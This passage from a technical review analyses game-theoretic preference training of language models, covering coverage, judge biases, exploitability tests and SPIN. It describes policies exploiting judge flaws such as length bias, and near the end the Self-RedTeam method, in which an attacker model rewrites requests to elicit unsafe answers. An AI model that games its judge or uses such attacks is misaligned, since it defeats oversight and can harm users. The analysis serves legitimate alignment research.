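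It is doubtful that real preference data come close to unilateral coverage. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proposes a pessimistic method for learning from fixed data. The method's guarantee depends on a similar coverage coefficient, and the paper estimates how large it might be. During one earlier RLHF run, the trained model came to give its answers, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. The KL divergence between two chat models from the same Gemma family was 456. The paper concludes that the coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

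### Do preference models depend less on who generated the data?

Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend much less than a reward model on the policy that produced the training answers. They also say that developers can keep a preference model and extend it with new data from an updated language model, but would have to learn a reward model again.

The argument is sound for pairs that appear in the data, as the extra a–c comparisons in the first section showed. In that example, the reward model's scores depended on how the pairs were sampled because the preferences did not fit a Bradley–Terry model. If they had, unlimited comparisons from any policy would have given the same score differences, as long as the comparisons linked all the answers.

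For pairs of answers outside the data, a reward model has the advantage over a general preference model. A reward model that has been trained on h losing to f can also predict how h compares with g, because it needs only one score per answer. A fully general preference model has to learn each pair separately or rely on however its network happens to generalise. Munos and colleagues' result applies only to answers that the data-generating policies can produce, and they note that with finite data the quality of the estimate depends on how much data there is nearby.

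A preference model's estimates depend less on who generated the data than a reward model's do, but its equilibrium guarantee depends more on who did. With rewards, the data only have to cover the policy that the developer wants to compete with, whereas with general preferences, covering the equilibrium is not enough. For methods that leave the model unchanged, Hosseini and colleagues find that the unavoidable loss with a reward model grows with the square root of one policy's coverage number. With a preference model, it grows in direct proportion to the largest coverage number of any policy.

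### What new comparisons change

Self-play generates new answers in every round, but whether they fill the gaps in the preference data depends on who compares them. If the same fixed judge does, it will repeat its old errors, and another thousand verdicts on d would still give it a win rate of about 60%. People would spot the mistake within about ten comparisons, because an answer that truly wins 10% of the time has less than a 0.2% chance of winning five or more out of ten.

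Fresh human comparisons therefore correct the judge's errors on overrated answers, because training makes those answers common enough for people to see. But they can miss underrated answers. Suppose that d really wins 60% of the time but the judge's estimate is 10%. Training makes d even rarer, so nobody compares it with anything and the error stays. The model settles on the mix of a, b and c, which loses to d 60% of the time.

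Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that waiting for the model to sample a good answer can take exponentially long, even if every comparison reflects true preferences. In their example, answer v always beats the usual answer u, u always beats a third answer w, and v and w tie. The starting model gives v and w a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each and otherwise answers u.

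INPO draws both answers from the current model, so it almost always compares u with u. Such a comparison provides no information because its loss is the same for every policy, so the update can leave the model unchanged. On average, the model has to produce about 134,000 answers before the first v or w appears at τ = 0.02, and about 36 billion at τ = 0.01.

The example makes v rarer as τ shrinks, so it doesn't show that lowering τ slows a given run exponentially. The waiting time is one divided by the probability of the missing answers. With a smaller τ, the regularised equilibrium can favour rarer answers, which take longer to find. In a real network, unlike in the example, training on a comparison between two slightly different versions of u may also make v more likely.

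Nan and colleagues propose to search for missing answers deliberately. Their method, ENPO, trains the main model alongside a second policy, the explorer, whose only job is to produce informative comparisons. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample pairs with one answer from an earlier version of the model and one from the explorer, and estimate how often each of these answers beats the current model.
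2. Update the model on these estimates, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping its own recent answers likely. This keeps the new model close to the old one.
3. Choose a new explorer whose answers could reveal the largest difference between the model and some alternative policy, relative to how well the comparisons so far have pinned that difference down.

In the example above, all comparisons so far are between u and u, so they provide no information about policies that differ on v. The third step rewards an explorer for producing v.

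The total regret over T rounds then grows roughly like √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/τ. This result is theoretical, and the algorithm needs a lot of data and computation. In every round, it re-estimates the win rates of all the answers sampled so far, which takes about 1,100 verdicts in round 10 and a million in round 100. It also has to search all the policies in the class for the best explorer, which nobody can do for a language model.

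The practical version, DENPO, keeps the extra term and replaces the search with an approximation that takes little computation. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each method, at several step sizes. The table shows length-controlled win rates (adjusted for answer length) on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the model scores 34.8% before this training.

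| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 × default | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 4 × default | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 × default | 30.2% | 58.3% |

Exploration brings no gain at the default step size. DENPO outperforms INPO at large step sizes, where INPO ends up worse than the untrained model. The stabilising term could explain this pattern at least as well as exploration does, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The training feedback also came from a fixed reward model, so these runs couldn't correct that model's errors. Because the reward model scores answers one at a time, its preferences have no cycles. The theorem about exploration is convincing, but the evidence that exploration helped this language model is weak.

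### Length

Judges also make systematic errors, and these are the easiest for training to exploit. The best-known example is length bias. Suppose an answer can have one of eleven lengths. Between two neighbouring lengths, people prefer the shorter by 55 to 45, while the judge prefers the longer by 55 to 45, an error of only 10 percentage points.

If the judge's and people's preferences both follow a Bradley–Terry model, the small differences add up. At the equilibrium for the judge's preferences, the model always gives the longest version, but people would prefer the shortest one 88% of the time. A developer might never see an error of that size, because self-play compares answers from the same model. These tend to be of similar length, so each round shows only a modest disagreement.

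In some published runs, the model's answers got longer without getting better. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral-7B under several self-play methods, all judged by PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Over three rounds of iterative IPO, the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.8% to 22.5%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 20.1%.

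How much a judge's bias affects a run evidently depends on the loss and the size of the updates, as well as on the judge. With the same judge and the same starting model, SPPO's answers grew only from 1,855 to 2,163 characters, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 24.8% to 28.5%.

### Position

Position bias can distort the reported win rates without changing the equilibrium. If the judge adds the same bonus to whichever answer comes first, and the model's answer always comes first, every payoff rises by the same amount. The equilibrium stays the same, but the reported win rates are too high. A developer can detect this by having the model play against itself, since its win rate should then be 50%.

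A bonus that varies from pair to pair is worse because wins and losses no longer balance. According to Shi and colleagues' conditions, the equilibrium may then include answers from outside the Smith set.

The usual remedy for position bias is to query the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Hosseini and colleagues do this in their evaluation, counting a win only if both verdicts agree and a draw otherwise. Swapping removes the advantage of either position but doesn't recover the lost information. If position alone decides the verdict on a share q of comparisons, averaging over both orders shrinks every margin by the factor 1 − q. When q is the same for all pairs, the unregularised equilibrium doesn't change, but the regularised equilibrium moves as if the penalty had grown from τ to τ/(1 − q), which is double the original penalty when q is one half.

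When q differs between pairs, the original equilibrium moves too. Suppose that in the three-answer game position decides half the comparisons of a with c and none of the others. The judge's margin for a over c then falls from 30 points to 15. Its equilibrium is about 42% a, 16% b and 42% c, and a rival that always answers a beats it 56% of the time.

### Near-identical answers

A third fault is overconfidence when comparing similar answers. When two answers say nearly the same thing, a good judge should give each a probability close to 50% of being preferred. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured the similarity of sampled answers with a text-embedding model and found that PairRM often gave extreme probabilities even when the similarity was above 0.9.

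Wrong verdicts between interchangeable answers hardly affect the equilibrium, because people would like the resulting policy equally well whichever answer the judge picked. They do cause harm during training. SPPO fits each answer's change in log-probability to its estimated win rate, so a confident verdict on two near-copies produces a large update based only on noise.

Chen and colleagues connect this to a decline they saw in SPPO on Llama-3-8B. Between the first and third rounds, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 31.0% to 29.8%. They call the second drop a severe collapse, but that overstates a loss of 1.2 percentage points. Over the same rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, and SPPO on Mistral-7B improved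 on all three tests.

Their remedy, S-SPPO, shrinks the judge's margin according to the similarity S of the two answers:

calibrated P̂ = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂ − 1/2)

If S is 0.95, a preference probability of 98% becomes 52.4%. The formula treats both answers alike, so the probabilities for a pair still sum to one and the game keeps its structure. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers.

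With S-SPPO, the Llama model improved from the first round to the third on both tests where SPPO had declined, from 8.03 to 8.22 on one and from 30.0% to 31.5% on the other. On AlpacaEval 2, this time with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator, its final length-controlled win rate was 47.5%, compared with 44.8% for SPPO. The second term alone gave 45.2%. Shrinking the margins alone gave 46.2%, so correcting the judge accounts for about half of a fairly small gain.

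The correction is risky where a small difference in wording matters. "Take the two medicines together" and "Don't take the two medicines together" may have very similar embeddings, in which case S-SPPO would shrink a margin that the judge had got right. The ε bound counts this as an error like any other, and it could be large for such a pair.

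## What have language-model training runs shown?

For the three-answer game, a few lines of arithmetic give the strongest rival and therefore the exploitability. Nobody can list all the rivals of a language model, so researchers report how often a trained model beats a few chosen opponents. These win rates show clearly that the methods improve models, but they are much weaker evidence that any model has come close to an equilibrium.

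### The first runs

In the 2023 experiments that accompanied Nash-MD, models learned to summarise text, and a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results. Each model trained against the blend described in the first section, with β ranging from 0 (the current model alone) to 1 (the starting model alone). The model trained with β = 0.125 beat the pure self-play model (β = 0) 59% of the time and the model trained only against the starting model (β = 1) 84% of the time.

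The model that trained only against the starting model had the lowest win rate against it, at 94% compared with 98% for pure self-play. A likely reason is that a model learns little from more comparisons once it wins nearly all of them, whereas an opponent that improves keeps the comparisons close.

The same table is weaker evidence about how self-play compares with RLHF. An RLHF model and the pure self-play model were almost level, and the model with β = 0.125 won 60% of its comparisons against RLHF. The researchers cautioned that this was not a fair comparison, because the two approaches had learnt from different judges.

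### Forty-two rounds with a small model

Liu and colleagues trained for far longer than anyone else described here. They started with Qwen2-1.5B and used prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions. They ran 42 rounds, each using a sixth of the prompts, for a total of seven passes through the set. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model picked the best and worst for training. The same preference model later judged the trained models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

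Iterative IPO improved fastest during the first pass, then fell behind while its answers quickly grew longer. INPO did better, but its win rate began to fall after five passes. COMAL was identical to INPO for two passes, then updated its reference policy and reduced its step size, and it kept improving until the sixth pass.

| COMAL's win rate against | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
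| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 55.2% | 58.4% |

With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so 51.3% is indistinguishable from a tie. Stopping INPO at its best checkpoint would have produced a model roughly as good as COMAL's. COMAL's benefit was mostly protection against the later decline. Even that may not come from the moving reference, since COMAL changed η from 500 to 100 at the same time, and no run changed the step size alone.

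### Larger models and a judge without cycles

For the ICLR 2026 version, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds, or three passes. COMAL won at least 60% of comparisons with every other method on Llama and at least 57% on Qwen2.5.

On Llama, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply in the seventh round at η = 500. They were stable at η = 10 but improved less. COMAL used η = 500 for six rounds and η = 10 afterwards, so its lead again combines the effects of the moving reference and a better step-size schedule. The Qwen2.5 comparison is cleaner because all the iterative methods kept η = 500 throughout.

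These step sizes are far outside the range of the convergence theorems. Liu and colleagues fixed ητ at 1/3, so η = 500 means τ ≈ 0.0007. At that τ, the geometric convergence rate for INPO's update is proven only for η up to about 0.0013. Real training stops short of the exact update, but nobody has shown that this makes the effective step small enough for the theorems to apply.

The judge in these larger runs also deserves a closer look. To imitate annotators who disagree, Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from two reward models:

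P(y ≻ y′) = ½ σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + ½ σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y′))

In general, no single Bradley–Terry score reproduces these probabilities, but the preferences they define can't form a cycle. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the average exceeds one half exactly when the two score differences sum to more than zero. So y beats y′ whenever r₁(y) + r₂(y) is greater than r₁(y′) + r₂(y′), which ranks all the answers. Barring ties, the equilibrium on each prompt is the answer with the highest r₁ + r₂, which is also the target of RLHF with that sum as its reward. The runs therefore compare optimisation methods, but can't show whether solving the game helps when preferences cycle.

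COMAL's lead also shrinks when GPT-4 is the judge. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare each model's responses with those of a fixed opponent.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0% | 21.3% | 14.7% | 22.3% |
| DPO, one round | 48.6% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 54.3% |
| Iterative IPO | 50.6% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
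| INPO | 51.6% | 41.0% | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| COMAL | 53.5% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 63.0% |

Iterative IPO is ahead of COMAL in three of the four columns. Liu and colleagues reply that they compared iterative IPO's best checkpoint with COMAL's last, and that a fixed opponent doesn't match COMAL's objective. Their own results give the second point some support, because a model's win rate against a weak opponent was a poor guide to how it did against a strong one. Under the training judge, COMAL beat the Llama starting model 90% of the time and iterative IPO beat it 94% of the time, but COMAL beat iterative IPO in 60% of direct comparisons.

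Nothing in COMAL ties the model to its starting point, which raised the worry that it would drift too far. Drift did no obvious damage to Llama, at least over 18 rounds. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 77.0% to 77.5%, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 66.4% to 63.3%. One round of DPO lowered the reasoning score by fifteen points.

### Which penalty?

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, added a penalty for distance from the starting model to the loss of SPPO, which has no such penalty. The penalty used so far in this report, KL(π, μ), is called reverse KL. Forward KL, or KL(μ, π), penalizes a model for dropping answers that the starting model gives. Tang and colleagues also tried a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily.

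Three models were trained for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM as the judge. The results below are for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2. They include Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
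| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL alone worked best on the other two models. It raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama-3-8B but only from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma-2-2B. Longer training did not help SPPO. Tang and colleagues ran their own copy for nine rounds, and its best result, 29.2%, came in the third round.

Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Tang and colleagues chose the type and strength of the penalty for each model but left SPPO at its default settings. The penalty had a much smaller effect in the original INPO runs, where removing it lowered scores by one to two points.

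Tang and colleagues think the penalty helps because PairRM is small and makes mistakes on answers unlike those of the starting model. If so, the penalised model does better because it ends up further from the equilibrium of PairRM's preferences. But they also found that a stronger reverse KL penalty made Mistral's answers longer, which fits this explanation poorly because a pull towards the starting model, whose answers are shorter, should have shortened them. Comparing SPPO with the penalised model under PairRM itself would help test the explanation. If SPPO won under PairRM but lost under GPT-4, the problem would be PairRM's mistakes. If it lost under both, the penalty would be correcting a problem in the training.

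### Nash Prox on Gemma

Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on instructions, then trained it further with a 2-billion-parameter pairwise judge. An advantage of their runs is that a separate evaluator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared the results on new prompts. Each figure is the row's win rate against the column, with a 99.9% confidence interval of at most 1.7 points on either side.

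| | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO | Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% | 46.6% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – | 43.7% |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |

Nash Prox beats both online IPO and online DPO. It differs from online IPO mainly in its second anchor, which is probably why it does better. Surprisingly, online DPO also beats online IPO, which is designed to reach the equilibrium, even though online DPO diverged in the same study's artificial games. So success in a small game did not predict which method would produce the better language model.

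Nash-MD and EGPO, two of the methods with the best theory, are missing from the table and are among the hardest to test. Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours, because Nash-MD requires sampling from blended models and EGPO requires repeatedly moving optimiser data in and out of memory.

### Rebuilding Direct Nash Optimization

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of the practical version of DNO. The experiments date from the second half of 2024. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model wrote five answers, and the teacher, GPT-4o, wrote a sixth and then scored all six from 0 to 6. The model then trained with the DPO loss on pairs of answers whose scores were far enough apart. Training ran for three rounds, each using a new third of the prompts plus some pairs from earlier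 rounds.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent.

| Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| DNO, round 3, open-weight scorer | 40.1% | 16.3% |
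| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The gains are large, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama overtakes the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But GPT-4o wrote many of the winning answers, scored the training data, judged the test and served as the opponent. A judge tends to favour models trained on its own output, which is called preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues cite measurements by Li and colleagues (2026), who put the average leakage at about 24% when the same model generates the data and judges, and at 3–9% when two models from the same family fill these roles. These figures come from other settings, so subtracting them from the gains here would not reliably correct for leakage.

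When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer, Llama's gain fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. The drop could mean that GPT-4o scores answers more accurately, or that the GPT-4o judge is biased toward models that GPT-4o helped train. Tsai and colleagues did not record who wrote the teacher's answers in those runs, so it is unclear how much of the leakage the swap removed.

The average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. The GPT-4o scorer had no instruction to control for length.

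Tsai and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time, using Llama in a separate configuration.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

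Each of the four removals seems to lower the length-adjusted win rate by six to nine points. By contrast, varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed that rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the required score gap changed it by at most 2.4. But three of the four removals lowered the raw win rate by less than one point or not at all, so the evidence for these ingredients depends on the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues have not validated for answers this long.

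Each configuration was run only once. Three runs with five samples and the default score gap scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%, which gives some idea of how much results can shift. The last run used different scripts and a cap on training steps, so the spread isn't pure chance, but it is as wide as most of the effects in the table.

The carried-over pairs are the part of the method closest to the theory. They keep answers from earlier versions of the model in the training data, which loosely resembles fictitious play. The run without them started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run that matches it, it scored 9.9 points lower after adjustment and 3.5 points lower on the raw measure. The answers from past opponents may have been damping a cycle, but the drop could equally come from ordinary forgetting, which carried-over data would reduce in any kind of training.

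### What produced the gains?

Most of the improvement probably came from fresh samples. In the Llama runs by Liu and colleagues, one-round IPO and the best checkpoint of iterative IPO used the same loss and judge, and each made one pass over the same prompts. The main difference was that iterative IPO sampled new answers and reset its reference after every sixth of the prompts. It beat one-round IPO 79% of the time, a much larger margin than COMAL's 60% against iterative IPO. Tsai and colleagues cite similar results from outside the game literature. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues found in 2025 that refreshing the samples every few updates works about as well as refreshing them constantly, and far better than using a fixed dataset.

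The effect of the teacher's answers is harder to assess. Without them, DNO scored 37.0%, the same as DPO on a fixed dataset. Tsai and colleagues say that this comparison isn't controlled, and that training DPO once on the teacher-rated pairs from the first round, with an equal number of updates, would settle the question. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2024 that simply imitating GPT-4's answers outperformed the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. Nobody has run that comparison for DNO.

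The original INPO runs trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with two different judges. With a judge that compares pairs, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6%, against 28.5% for iterative DPO. With a reward model, whose preferences can't cycle, INPO reached 37.6%, against 28.3%. So about two thirds of INPO's lead remained when there were no cycles to handle. The rest could come from handling cycles, or just from the pairwise judge being more accurate.

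DNO's training data can't contain a cycle either, because GPT-4o gives each answer one score. Of the runs since Nash-MD, only the 42-round run, RSPO, Nash Prox and half of the INPO runs used a judge that could have had cyclic preferences, and none of them reports separate results for the prompts where the judge's preferences were cyclic. The game formulation ought to matter most on those prompts, so its own contribution remains unmeasured. I would guess it is small, because cycles seem to be rare.

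### What win rates say about equilibrium

A model that loses to any rival more than half the time is not at the equilibrium of the original game. After three rounds of DNO, Mistral's raw win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5%. Under that judge, its exploitability is at least 0.31. The 64% of comparisons that INPO lost to COMAL on Llama put its exploitability at 0.14 or more under the training judge. (Neither result rules out the regularised equilibrium, whose guarantee is weaker.)

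A model's wins show much less than its losses about how exploitable it is. DNO's Llama won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which gives a lower bound of 0.017 on its exploitability, within one standard error of zero. COMAL beat every model in its table, so its lower bound is zero, the same as with no comparisons at all. None of those opponents had been trained to beat COMAL.

The three-answer game shows how misleading a small tournament can be. If the entrants are a policy that always answers b, one that always answers c and one that gives each answer a third of the time, the policy that always answers c wins. It beats the other two 90% and 53% of the time, respectively. It would lose 80% of the time to a policy that always answers a, which this tournament doesn't include.

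A score that levels off is also weak evidence that a model has reached the equilibrium. In the 42-round run, INPO at η = 500 barely improved between rounds 12 and 24, and its later decline led Liu and colleagues to suspect that it had converged, overfitted or both. COMAL started from INPO's round-12 checkpoint and kept improving, so that checkpoint was not at the original equilibrium. Overfitting is plausible because seven passes with three epochs each meant training on every prompt 21 times, though with new answers in each pass. The learning rate also fell towards zero within every round, which can slow a model's changes enough to make it appear to have converged.

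Most training runs are too short to show whether self-play converges or cycles. The main results for SPPO, INPO, RSPO and the rebuilt DNO all come from three rounds of training, while plain self-play in the three-answer game took 34 rounds to complete one cycle.

### A direct test

Exploitability is defined by the strongest rival, so the natural way to measure it is to go looking for one:

1. Freeze the finished model, including its sampling temperature.
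2. Train a rival from the same starting model, using its win rate against the frozen model as the reward. The opponent no longer moves, so this is an ordinary RLHF problem and can't circle.
3. Give the rival at least as much computation as the original run had, and try several step sizes.
4. Compare the two on new prompts, under the training judge and under a judge that neither model trained with.

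If the rival beats the frozen model 62% of the time under the training judge, the frozen model's exploitability under that judge is at least 0.12. For a method that aims at the regularised equilibrium, the tester should subtract from this figure τ times the rival's KL divergence from the starting model beyond the frozen model's own.

A rival that wins 62% of comparisons under both the training judge and the held-out judge probably gives better answers, but if its win rate drops to 50% under the held-out judge, it is more likely exploiting a flaw in the training judge. In that case, the original run still failed to reach the equilibrium under its training judge, but reaching it might not have made the model any better.

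A rival's failure to win is inconclusive, because its training may have been too weak. The tester can check this by using the same procedure to train a rival against a model with a known weakness, such as one trained to answer every question in a single sentence. If that rival can't win either, the first rival's failure is little evidence that the model being tested is hard to beat.

Sample size also matters. With 805 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 points, and reducing it to ±2 points takes about 2,400 prompts. Reporting results by prompt type requires more prompts, but it would show whether a model that breaks even on average loses badly on some types.

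Before training a rival, a developer could try two searches that take less compute. One is to play the finished model against its earlier checkpoints, which the developer already has. In the 34-round simulation of plain self-play, this would have exposed the circling, because the policy from round 10 beats the one from round 34 about 60% of the time. The other needs no training. For each prompt, the developer samples 64 answers from the starting model, keeps the one that does best against a few of the frozen model's answers, and then scores it against new answers from the frozen model. Both searches give valid lower bounds, though usually looser ones than a trained rival would give.

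None of the language-model runs above included a rival trained for this purpose. Tiapkin and colleagues define exploitability but plot it only for artificial games small enough to compute it exactly. Compute is not much of an obstacle at this scale. Each iterative method in the 18-round comparison took about 100 hours on eight GPUs, so training a rival for the same time would have used about as much compute as adding one more method to the comparison.

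## What does equilibrium mean when the opponent is an attacker, human-written text or a crowd of models?

So far the opponent has been another policy that answers the same prompt, and equilibrium has meant that no rival wins more than half the time. Other self-play methods set the model against its training text, an attacker or several opponents at once. Papers on these methods also discuss equilibrium or convergence, but the end point guarantees something different in each case.

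### Passing for the training text

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, a method without a preference judge. It starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and it uses the same examples again. In each round, the current model π answers the prompts in the dataset. A new copy, π⁺, then learns to tell the dataset's answer y from the model's answer y′. The copy's own probabilities serve as its verdict:

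h = log( π⁺(y)/π(y) ) − log( π⁺(y′)/π(y′) )

A large h means that the copy has made the dataset's answer more likely relative to the old model's answer. SPIN minimises the average of

log( 1 + e^(−h/η) )

over all such pairs, and the copy becomes the opponent in the next round. This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the winner every time. The model's own answer never wins, even when it is better.

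When the model's distribution equals q, the distribution of the dataset's answers, no further update can lower the loss. The two answers in a pair are then interchangeable, so h and −h are equally likely. The loss is convex in h, so the average of its values at h and −h is at least its value at zero, log 2. Leaving the model unchanged makes h zero and reaches this minimum. Chen and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if the two distributions differ, some change to the model lowers the loss for a suitable choice of η. Both results assume that the network can express q.

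The exact update is

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−η) · q(y)^η

This has the same form as the blend in Nash-MD, with the training text in place of the starting model. The paper concludes that training naturally converges to q, but with exact updates, convergence depends on the step size η. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the dataset's by 1 − η, so the gap shrinks only if η is below 2. Suppose the dataset gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model starts at 50–50. At η = 0.5, the model gives A 67% of the time after one round and 74% after two. At η = 4, it gives A 99.6% of the time after one round and almost never after two. Inexact updates may reduce these swings in practice.

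At SPIN's fixed point, nobody can tell the model's answers from the dataset's, whether or not people prefer those answers. If every answer in the dataset for the three-answer game is *c*, SPIN's fixed point is to always answer *c*, and a rival that always answers *a* beats it 80% of the time.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same target, since its loss is also smallest when the model's distribution equals q. SPIN can therefore only bring the model closer to a target that the initial fine-tuning missed. In the original experiments, four rounds of SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2, while two more passes of supervised fine-tuning added at most about one point. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and later rounds progressively less.

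Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the model can perform. They describe the target as human-generated, but the text in these experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so another language model's writing set that limit.

### Imitation as a two-player game

In SPIN, the "players" are two versions of one model, and it is not obvious what game they are playing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, identify it as adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics. One player chooses a scoring function r and the other chooses the policy π. The scorer tries to maximise

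(average r on the dataset's answers) − (average r on π's answers) − ψ(r)

and the policy tries to minimise it. The term ψ(r) keeps the scores from growing without limit. SPIN needs no second network because the log-ratio between two successive models serves as the score.

This makes a convergence proof possible. If all scores lie between −R and R, the duality gap after K rounds is at most a constant times

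(D + B) · R² / √K

Here D limits the policies' KL divergence from the dataset, and B limits how much the scoring function can change. The rate is the usual 1/√K, but it applies to the average of all K policies, whereas developers deploy the last one. Li and colleagues list this mismatch among their limitations. The theorem also assumes that the networks can express the true policy and scoring function, and it replaces SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one.

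SPIN doesn't satisfy the bound on scores either, because log-ratios can be arbitrarily large. On one model, the size of SPIN's gradients fell from near 10,000 to about 0.0001. Li and colleagues therefore propose SPIF, which uses a squared loss to pull the scores towards a fixed positive value on the dataset's answers and a fixed negative value on the model's own. They argue that a smaller R gives a tighter guarantee. Some of that advantage is only a change of units, since halving all the permitted scores also halves the gap between any policy and the dataset.

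The table averages their results on four tests of knowledge and common sense.

| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPIF, three rounds | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN ends within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on every model, which is unsurprising because the two methods have the same target. SPIF shares that target, so its lead of one or two points over SPIN probably comes from steadier training.

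Li and colleagues also rewrite SPPO and INPO as imitation of a preference judge, and conclude that existing self-play methods can't improve a model without limit. The conclusion is sound for a fixed judge, but SPIN and preference-based methods have different limits. With SPIN, the model can at best match answers that somebody has already written. A judge may correctly rate an answer above anything in the dataset, so preference-based self-play can go beyond the data as long as the judge's ratings stay reliable.

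### A defender and an attacker

In safety training, the opponent writes the prompt instead of a competing answer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make the defender make a mistake, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

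The theory uses a simpler game. A reward model gives each answer a rating r between −1 and 1. Unsafe answers get −1 and safe ones get zero or more. The defender wants a high average rating and the attacker a low one, so the game is zero-sum. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium there is a prompt x₀ to which the defender gives an unsafe answer.
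2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the average rating to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any alternative, so the average rating at equilibrium must be −1.
3. A defender that refused every prompt would get at least zero against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

This is much stronger than a guarantee of winning half the time. It covers every prompt, including those the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because the attacker could switch to them.

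### What the safety theorem needs

The theorem defines safety by the reward model's rating, and errors in that rating also distort the attacker's training. If the classifier labels a harmful answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and isn't trained to find more like it. Self-play therefore concentrates on the failures that the classifier can already recognise.

Step 3 requires a refusal to count as safe for every prompt, so in the simple game a useless model that refuses everything can satisfy the theorem. Suppose a refusal always gets zero and, for some harmful request, no answer gets more than zero. Then an attacker that always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything are in equilibrium, because the defender can't improve on zero and the attacker gets zero whatever it sends.

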